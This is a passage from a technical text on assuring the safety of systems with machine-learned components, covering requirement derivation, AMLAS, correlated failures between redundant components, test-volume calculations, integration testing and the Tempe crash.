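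The derivation starts with the severity of a failure. A missing alert counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for signs, so the limit for the alert function is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses an earlier fault tree's allowance of 4 in 10,000 flights for signs that the learned component misses. Halving this for an average of two signs per flight gives 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

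The component must detect a sign from up to 85 m away. At the maximum taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and 20 m while braking, which leaves about 19 m for detection. Pai assumes 12 images are available over this distance and requires the component to confirm a sign when at least six of them contain a detection. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

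If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin and gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000. So a network that finds the sign in only 90 per cent of images could, on these assumptions, support a component that confirms it more than 99.98 per cent of the time.

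Pai also calculates how many test images would be enough. The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true rate (half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124), with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound, gives 26,393 images. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could require fewer. But the images must be independent, so the applicant could not just collect thousands of frames from a few approaches to the same sign.

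The calculation assigns the network a probability of failure. Aviation engineers do not normally do this for software and rely on a strict development process instead. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts cannot give software a failure probability at all, because it does not fail at random. Pai agrees that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, but attributes the randomness to the images it receives and defines the probability as the share of them it gets wrong in the long run. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the probability depend on the operating domain, so the same network could have a different failure probability at an airport with more fog.

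Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are correlated and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements but not for checking them. If all of a network's misses fell on the same approaches, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. But a network that missed exactly six of the 12 images on every approach would have a miss rate of 0.5 and still confirm every sign. The per-image figure is therefore a useful target for developers, but the evidence for safety has to come from testing the whole component on real sequences against the limit of 2 in 10,000.

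The method also covers only missed signs so far. Pai says that leaving out false detections and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

### The AMLAS steps

Hawkins and colleagues describe a more general procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York. It is meant mainly for models trained on labelled examples, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. The first two of AMLAS's six stages produce the component's safety requirements.

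Engineers start with the system's safety requirements and descriptions of its design, its environment and the learned component. They use these to decide what the component must do to control its contribution to each hazard. They write the requirement without mentioning machine learning, so that it would apply equally to hand-written software.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through this for a car's stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will pass over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing a sign. They then use the frame rate and the car's decision rules to work out how many frames must contain a detection,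 and the car's speed and braking to work out how far away detection must begin. In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 m, report a false sign in less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Next, the engineers record why this is the right scope for the component's safety case. They translate the requirements into properties that developers can measure in the model. These must cover performance and also robustness, which is the model's ability to perform well when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Domain experts review the result, or engineers simulate a system that only just meets the requirements and see whether it behaves safely. Finally, the engineers record the argument and evidence that the translation is valid.

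The translation can lose information. Paterson and colleagues replace their three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions. This common benchmark score combines missed objects, false detections and how well the boxes fit. Two detectors could both score 0.90 while one missed more signs and the other raised more false alarms. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, but they do not show this themselves. Hawkins and colleagues had warned against relying too heavily on one measure.

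A requirement can also omit something that another component needs. An example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues allows a box around a pedestrian to be up to 10 per cent larger than necessary. Versions 4.1 and 4.2 of the truck's camera detector would both meet this requirement, but replacing one with the other caused the predictor's 6.8 m error.

### What AMLAS takes from the system analysis

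AMLAS assumes that engineers have already given the component the right system safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption and leave its proof to the safety case for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues likewise say that engineers must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system.

If the truck's integrator had used only the fault tree above, it might have required only accurate positions from the tracker. It could then have followed every AMLAS step and approved a tracker that discards a person's history. AMLAS partly addresses this problem by requiring engineers to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them for use in the system-level analysis. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system whose deployment revealed a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The system could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of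 the tissue, and this discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

For the truck, the fault tree and STPA together might give the first AMLAS stage these requirements, all invented:

| Learned component | Safety requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Misses a person in at most one hazardous encounter in 1,000 | Fault tree |
| Lidar detector | Misses a person in at most one hazardous encounter in 1,000 | Fault tree |
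| Object classifier | Does not label a person as a fixed object | STPA |
| Free-space segmenter | Does not mark ground occupied by a person as free | STPA |
| Tracker | Keeps an object's history when its label changes | STPA |
| Motion predictor | Does not treat a short track as evidence that a person is standing still | STPA |
| Operating-domain detector | Reports fog before it prevents detection at 30 m | STPA |
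| Trajectory planner | Keeps braking until the person is clear of the path | STPA |

Only the detectors have numerical limits. The other six components were also trained on data, so each will sometimes fail to meet its requirement, and the integrator has to decide how often each may fail.

The AMLAS requirements stages give no rule for dividing an allowance among several learned components. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider redundancy, and say that a backup provided by "other, non-machine-learnt components" may reduce the burden on a learned component. This advice does not cover the truck's pair of detectors, because the lidar detector is also learned. The worked examples don't help much either. Pai derives requirements for one learned component, as do Paterson and colleagues, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reduces an automated braking system to a learned pedestrian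 detector and a hand-written controller.

AMLAS produces a separate safety case for each component, so the integrator has to track the total risk. Suppose six teams, working separately, each allowed their component one dangerous error in a million encounters, and any such error could cause a collision. With the allowance already given to the detectors, the total could reach seven collisions in a million encounters, seven times the target, even if every component met its requirement.

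## Combining the components' error rates into a figure for the system

The total of seven collisions in a million encounters came from adding error rates, while the detectors' figure of one in a million came from multiplying them. Adding gives an upper limit however the errors are related, but the much lower figure from multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, which is hard to show for learned components.

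### Components in series and in parallel

Components are in series when the system needs all of them to be right. If component i is right with probability rᵢ and the errors are independent, then

P(all right) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

If five components are each right 99.9 per cent of the time and err independently, all five are right at once 0.999⁵ = 99.5 per cent of the time. Independence hardly matters here, because the figure would still be 99.5 per cent if no two components ever erred on the same input, and 99.9 per cent if all five always erred together. The formula may also overstate the system's failure rate, because it counts any component error as a system failure. Two errors can cancel out, as the camera detector's tall boxes and the predictor's 10 per cent correction did before the update.

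Components are in parallel when one correct answer is enough. The truck's two detectors are in parallel if it brakes whenever either of them reports a person. Then

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses | camera misses),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the misses are independent, the last factor is the lidar detector's ordinary miss rate, and the result is the truck's budget of 10⁻⁶. But if the lidar detector misses 10 per cent of the people the camera detector misses, the result is 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the budget. The truck would then hit someone about once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10 million.

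Separate tests would not reveal this, since each detector would still miss only one person in 1,000. The dependence would also look weak by the usual measure. The correlation between the two detectors' misses would be about 0.1, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always miss together. But keeping the joint rate within even twice the budget would require a correlation of no more than about 0.001.

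The parallel arrangement also increases false alarms, because the truck brakes if either detector reports a person who isn't there. The integrator could require both detectors to agree, but then a miss by either one could cause a collision, and the miss rate would rise to about two in 1,000.

### Why components fail together

Suppose that dust hangs over the road in 1 per cent of the truck's hazardous encounters (the figures here are invented). Each detector misses one person in ten in dust and nobody in clear air, so each misses one person in 1,000 overall and meets its requirement. Even if the two detectors' misses within the dust are independent, both miss the person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all encounters. Whenever the camera detector misses someone, the truck is in dust, where the lidar detector misses one person in ten. Dust would have this effect even if the detectors shared no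 data, code or hardware.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this reasoning into a general form. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. Their model starts with all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, so it measures how difficult the input is. If two programs are chosen at random and given the same random input, then

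P(one given program fails) = mean of θ,

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared mean is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero if all inputs that occur are equally difficult, and positive otherwise. So even programmers who never communicate will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts. In the dust example, the squared mean is 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which add up to 10⁻⁴.

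Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that when one of two programs fails on an unknown input, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In their small worked example, a single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs, and a pair fails together on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times the rate expected if the failures were independent.

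Eckhardt and Lee also estimated how many extra programs this dependence could require. They assumed a population in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any program. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it would take 17. If more than half the population fails on a particular input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

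The model was about hand-written programs, but its reasoning also applies to networks that different builders might train for the same task, because some inputs are hard for all of them. The National Academies committee notes that darkness, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust can make an image ambiguous, particularly for distant objects. Training can make the problem worse because it tends to lower the average error by allowing more mistakes in rare cases. Two networks trained on similar data are therefore likely to do badly in the same rare cases.

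Using different sensors can help if their weaknesses occur in different conditions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose the camera detector misses people only in darkness and the lidar detector only in dust. Each condition again covers 1 per cent of encounters, and the detector it affects misses one person in ten. The joint miss rate is 10⁻⁶ if darkness and dust coincide only by chance, and zero if they never coincide. But it could approach 10⁻⁴ if the trucks travel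 in convoy mainly at night and raise dust. The integrator therefore needs to know how often the two conditions occur together in the operating domain, as well as which conditions impair each detector.

A common-cause failure can also start with a physical event, such as mud covering both sensors, or with a fault in something the detectors share, such as the software that runs the models. If such failures occurred in one encounter in 100,000, the joint miss rate would be at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the budget, and retraining the models could not bring it below that. Auditors can look for such causes by checking the shared data sets, pre-trained networks and software versions listed in the inventory.

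### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simplified missile-defence program, which reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

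The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

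The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and each shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

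Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, and the programs were short. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other applications, but they noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that later experiments confirmed the finding.

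Littlewood and colleagues recount that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not establish how reliable a particular system is. Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 families for extra confidence, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against such software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their communication with system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

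### Correlated errors between machine-learning models

Recent measurements of correlated errors come mainly from language models, many of which researchers can test on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

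All 15 models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions, or about one in 62. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, with independent errors, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000. Ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared errors, but those would also be causes of failure common to all the models.

More accurate models can make more correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. If vision models follow the same pattern, replacing both of the truck's detectors with more accurate ones would lower each detector's miss rate but could raise the proportion of misses they share.

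These results suggest that an integrator should expect the components' errors to be dependent, but they do not provide a figure for the truck. How often models agree on a wrong answer differs from how likely one is to err when another does, and the truck's budget depends on the second quantity. The truck also brakes if either detector finds the person, which corresponds to the 98.4 per cent figure, and does not need a vote. A group of models answering legal questions, by contrast, has no way to tell which one is right.

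### Why a component's score changes inside the bundle

The series formula can be written without assuming independence, by making each component's probability depend on the components before it:

P(all right) = P(A right) × P(B right | A right) × P(C right | A and B right) × …

A component's own test measures something else, namely the probability that it is right on its test data. The truck's motion predictor passed its test on clean recordings, but on the road it receives whatever tracks the tracker produces, so its error rate there is

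P(wrong) = P(wrong | good track) × P(good track) + P(wrong | broken track) × P(broken track).

Suppose the predictor is wrong on one good track in 1,000 and on half of the broken ones, and that 2 per cent of tracks are broken (all invented figures). Its error rate is then 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.011, about eleven times its test error rate. Nearly all the errors come from broken tracks, which were not in the test. An integrator who put the test error rate into the series formula would get a wrong answer even if the formula were right. Adding the components' test error rates would not fix this, because the sum is a reliable upper limit only when the rates are measured on the inputs that components actually receive.

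Even correct upstream results can differ from the data used to test the predictor. Version 4.2 of the camera detector produced tighter, better boxes than version 4.1, but those boxes caused the predictor's 6.8 m error. The predictor's failure probability therefore applies only to particular versions of the tracker and detector.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate much as Pai does, by how often the inputs it gets wrong occur in use. In a bundle, upstream components affect how often a network receives each input, so any change to them can change its error rate even if the network stays the same. The tracker, for example, is part of the environment of the truck's predictor, and Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that engineers could not use test results from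 one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the integrator needs enough encounters that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5 per cent of the time. That gives

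n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

The table applies this to the truck, assuming no failures during the test and 0.1 hazardous encounters per hour.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| One detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | 30,000 hours |
| Both detectors miss in at most one encounter in a million | 3 million encounters | 30 million hours |
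| At most one collision per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 30 million hours |

A fleet of 100 trucks driving day and night would take 34 years to cover 30 million hours. One collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. An update could also restart the count of hours. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after a repair, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault than it removed.

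Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers tested the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor on about 46,000 demands without a failure, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands with 99 per cent confidence. For the truck, an integrator could stage 3,000 encounters on a test track much faster than they would occur on the road.

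This is why builders want to multiply component results. If both detectors get through the same 3,000 encounters without a miss, the integrator can claim a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 for each. If the integrator also assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, multiplying the two rates gives at most one in a million. Supporting that claim without the assumption would take 3 million encounters.

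Testing the independence assumption directly would not save any work. The integrator would have to show that the lidar detector misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people the camera detector misses. That would take 3,000 camera misses, or 3 million encounters at one miss per 1,000. Strong dependence is easier to find. If the lidar detector missed 10 per cent of the people the camera detector missed, about 29 camera misses, or 29,000 encounters, would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a joint miss. A test of that size could well show that the detectors are too dependent, but not that they are independent enough.

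### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this argument for software in general. They considered "ultrareliable" systems, whose allowed failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The truck's target is right at that boundary. For an aircraft system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

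Butler and Finelli then considered ways to avoid such long tests. One way is for engineers to repair each fault as they find it, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate the trend. Using data from six earlier programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

Voting among several programs can reduce a system's calculated failure rate, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability lies between zero and about 10⁻², which is a million times higher than the first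 figure.

Long tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so that independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence in less reliable systems but can never establish it for ultrareliable ones. They saw only two options, both unattractive. Engineers could accept a less demanding target that they can test, or they could stop expecting experiments to confirm the figure.

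A pair of detectors could meet the truck's budget even though nobody could demonstrate this by testing, so the argument does not show that redundant systems are unsafe.

### What prior evidence can add

Assessors may have evidence besides test results, such as how carefully the builders worked, how earlier versions performed and what the design rules out. In a Bayesian calculation, they express this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then update it with the test results.

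A simple prior treats the earlier evidence as equivalent to some number of failure-free hours, which count towards the 30 million that the truck needs. If the integrator can drive the truck for only 1 million hours, the earlier evidence must be worth the other 29 million, and someone has to justify that number. A previous version's hours may count for much less than their full number, because even a more accurate detector can make the whole truck less safe.

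A different kind of prior gives some probability to the system having no faults at all, so that each failure-free hour makes perfection more credible. Suppose the assessor gives perfection a probability π and cautiously assumes that, otherwise, the failure rate is just above the target t. After n hours without a failure, the probability that the system does not meet its target is

(1 − π)e⁻ⁿᵗ / [π + (1 − π)e⁻ⁿᵗ].

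Most of the reduction in test hours comes from the prior. To reach 95 per cent confidence that the truck meets its target, an assessor who starts with π = 0.5 still needs about 29 million hours. With π = 0.9 the requirement falls to about 7.5 million, and with π = 0.95 it falls to zero, because the assessor was already 95 per cent confident before the test began.

Such a prior may be reasonable for a short hand-written program that engineers can check completely. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that it can apply to a learned model, because failures are too easy to find and a perfect model for a real application seems unlikely to exist. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that, for software in general, a short period without failures adds little to confidence about a much longer one, even when there are other reasons for confidence.

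### Testing each condition separately

The integrator can also replace the assumption of independence with a weaker one. Suppose the detectors' misses are independent within each condition, such as clear air, dust, fog or darkness, but not necessarily across all of them. If the lidar detector misses at most a proportion b of people in its worst condition, then

P(both miss) ≤ b × P(camera misses).

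With b = 10⁻³ and an average camera miss rate of 10⁻³, the truck meets its budget of 10⁻⁶, even if the camera detector's misses all occur in the lidar detector's worst condition. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a similar conservative bound for a system with one software channel and one hardware-only channel.

For the lidar detector, the integrator would need about 3,000 failure-free encounters in every condition instead of 3,000 overall. Ten conditions would take 30,000 encounters, or somewhat more if the integrator wanted 95 per cent confidence in all ten limits at once. That is about a hundredth of the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. The National Academies committee recommends measuring each component's error rate scenario by scenario. The lidar detector in the dust example would fail the per-condition test, because it misses one person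 in ten in dust, a hundred times the limit.

The saving depends on a list of conditions detailed enough that, within each one, no hidden factor makes people harder for both detectors to find. Dark clothes could be such a factor for a person beside a hedge, since they can be hard to see and also reflect less laser light. If the list's only entry is "clear air", 3,000 encounters in clear air may include nobody dressed like that.

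## Testing the components together

The truck's failure at dusk comes from how the classifier, the tracker and the motion predictor interact, so testing the lidar detector would not expose it, even in every condition. The integrator has to run those three components together in a scene that makes the label change.

### Adding one component at a time

Guidance on systems integration from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) describes an incremental procedure. Testers examine a component alone, add it to the components already joined, test the group, record what changed, and repeat. Hand-checked data can stand in for the output of a component that has not yet been added.

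Suppose the integrator runs 10,000 simulated dusk crossings at each step and counts the motion predictor's wrong forecasts. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What is running | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motion predictor, with hand-checked tracks | 10 |
| 2 | Tracker added, with hand-checked detections and labels | 10 |
| 3 | Camera detector added | 12 |
| 4 | Lidar detector added | 11 |
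| 5 | Object classifier added | 110 |

The count jumps when the integrator adds the classifier, but this does not prove that the classifier is at fault, because the jump would have come with the tracker if the integrator had added that last. To check whether the tracker is at fault, the integrator can leave the classifier as it is and change the tracker so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. If the count falls back to about 10, the tracker's rule was turning harmless label changes into wrong forecasts.

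These forecasts are emergent behaviour, since no component produces them alone. CDAO's guidance warns that if testers go straight from component tests to the full system, the source of such behaviour can be hard or impossible to find. In a complete truck, the only symptom might be that it held its speed, and any of the eight components could be responsible. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework.

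The CDAO guidance also notes that AI components may need to be trained together to be compatible. The integrator could retrain the motion predictor on tracks from the real classifier and tracker, so that its training examples include broken tracks. This would probably reduce the wrong forecasts but make the predictor dependent on particular versions of the other two components. A similar dependence on an old detector caused the 6.8 m error. The integrator cannot retrain Supplier A's sealed classifier.

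A later guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends testing single components first, such as a target detector and its camera, then assemblies, such as all the perception modules, and finally whole vehicles and teams of vehicles. The guidebook calls integration testing necessary but not sufficient, because some effects may arise only in complex real environments. If the truck's integrator had simulated crossings at noon, when the labels stayed constant, all five counts might have been about 10.

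### The Tempe crash

The 2018 pedestrian death in Tempe resembles the truck's failure, and investigators could reconstruct it almost to the tenth of a second. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how Uber's software labelled the woman and the path it predicted for her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night, on a dry road with street lighting.

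| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
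| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, and it also used the label to decide what goal, if any, to assume for the object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane and that an "other" object would stay still. It assumed no goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could forecast a crossing from the person's measured velocity if it kept the label "pedestrian". It did not make that forecast for the woman because it never labeled her a pedestrian.

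At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner found a path to the right of what seemed to be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian was in the car's lane and the path no longer worked. The software then classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

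When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake at full strength when that would only soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

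A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how two of these design choices combined: the one-second delay before braking and the limit on how fast braking could build up. The car was about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency. Without the delay, but with the same limit, it would have hit her at a speed in the low or mid 30s mph. Uber later raised the limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit but the same delay, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake and would have lost about 1 mph more. Both changes together would have cut the impact speed to the low 20s mph. An engineer who tested each change separately could have concluded that neither was worth much.

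Most of the functions behaved as a test of each one alone might have required. The next table lists hypothetical tests that the recorded behaviour would have passed.

| Function | Possible test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect an object 100 m away | Radar detected her at about 107 m |
| Tracking | Start a new history when the label changes | It started one at each change |
| Path prediction | Forecast that a vehicle will follow its lane | It did so at 3.9 seconds |
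| Planning | Find a path around a stationary object | It found one at 1.5 seconds |
| Emergency response | Wait one second in case of a false alarm | It waited one second |

Classification is the exception, because every label was wrong. But a classifier that made such mistakes could still pass a test of average accuracy, and a test that scored each image separately would not measure how often the label changed.

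Volvo's own emergency braking was another function that might have worked alone. Uber's system switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber resolved these conflicts between the systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which command should take priority. It then ran both systems together.

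The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight part of the road. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing between junctions. More trips would not have corrected the software's design, which did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there.

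### How many combinations there are

The truck's eight components form 28 pairs, 56 triples, and 247 groups of two or more in total. Adding one component at a time tests only seven of these groups. Skipping the others is reasonable where components do not exchange data, but such components can still affect each other through shared software or the truck's movement.

Each group can also face many different conditions. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, surrounding traffic, adversaries and friendly vehicles, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Fifteen factors with four possible values each give 4¹⁵, or about 1.1 billion, combinations, and 20 such factors give about 1.1 trillion. The share of program lines that a test runs, the measure used for Apollo above, does not show how many of these conditions the test covers,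 because a few ordinary trips might run most of the code while meeting few of these conditions.

The guidebook recommends design of experiments, a statistical approach to choosing tests that gets as much information as possible from a given number of them. A related method, combinatorial test design, ensures that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one test. Suppose the integrator varies four factors with three values each. Testing every combination would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but the nine below contain every pair.

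| Test | Light | Air | Person carries or pushes | Person's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Nothing | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Dust | Box | Walking across |
| 3 | Day | Rain | Bicycle | Running across |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Box | Running across |
| 5 | Dusk | Dust | Bicycle | Standing |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Nothing | Walking across |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Bicycle | Walking across |
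| 8 | Night | Dust | Nothing | Running across |
| 9 | Night | Rain | Box | Standing |

If dusk and walking are enough to make the classifier's label switch, test 6 can expose the failure. If the failure also needs dust, none of the nine tests can expose it, because the person is standing still in the only test with both dusk and dust. Any three of the factors have 27 combinations of values, and the plan includes only nine, or a third, of them. Test 7 happens to match the conditions in Tempe, but an equally valid plan could have left that combination out. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests.

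The plan also has no column for clothing, so it would not deliberately test for the dark coat in front of a dark hedge. Passing a test once is weaker evidence for a learned component than for ordinary code with a simple rule. Two people walking across at dusk in the rain fit the same row, but the classifier may recognise one and not the other. The integrator therefore has to repeat each row with different people and backgrounds. Supporting a failure rate limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 repetitions without a failure.

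### Searching for failures

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. A program simulates random scenes and scores each one, for example by how close a truck comes to a person. It keeps the scenes where the truck came closest, alters them slightly, and simulates them again. After many rounds, it may find a collision that tests planned in advance would have missed.

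The score has to guide the search towards the failure. In the dusk crossing, the distance may not change until the label switches, so the program has no way to measure whether it is getting closer to the failure. A second score could help, such as one that measures how close the classifier is to changing its label.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) used several scores in this way to find failures caused by interactions between features, which are separate functions of a car such as emergency braking and cruise control. The scores combined ordinary measures of test coverage with new ones aimed at interactions. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, searches using the combined scores found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches using scores based on coverage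 alone or on failures alone. This shows that the choice of score matters, but it doesn't show how often the failures would occur on the road, because the search deliberately looks for unusual scenes. The group's later paper, *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), notes that most repair methods had dealt with faults in single programs.

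Falsification, the search for a case in which a system breaks a stated requirement, is harder when it includes camera images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so a program can try only a tiny share of all images. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces the problem by searching the learned component and the rest of the system separately. The paper's example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m from an obstacle.

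One way to test a car's image classifier together with the rest of the system is to simulate the system twice, first with an imaginary classifier that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. If the car fails to keep a safe distance even with the perfect classifier, the fault lies elsewhere in the system. If it keeps a safe distance even with the classifier that is always wrong, classification errors do not matter in that situation. The remaining situations, where the result depends on the classifier, are called the region of uncertainty. Testers sample images from this region to find ones that the real neural network gets wrong, then return each error to the full simulation to see whether it breaks the requirement. If it does not, they narrow the region and continue.

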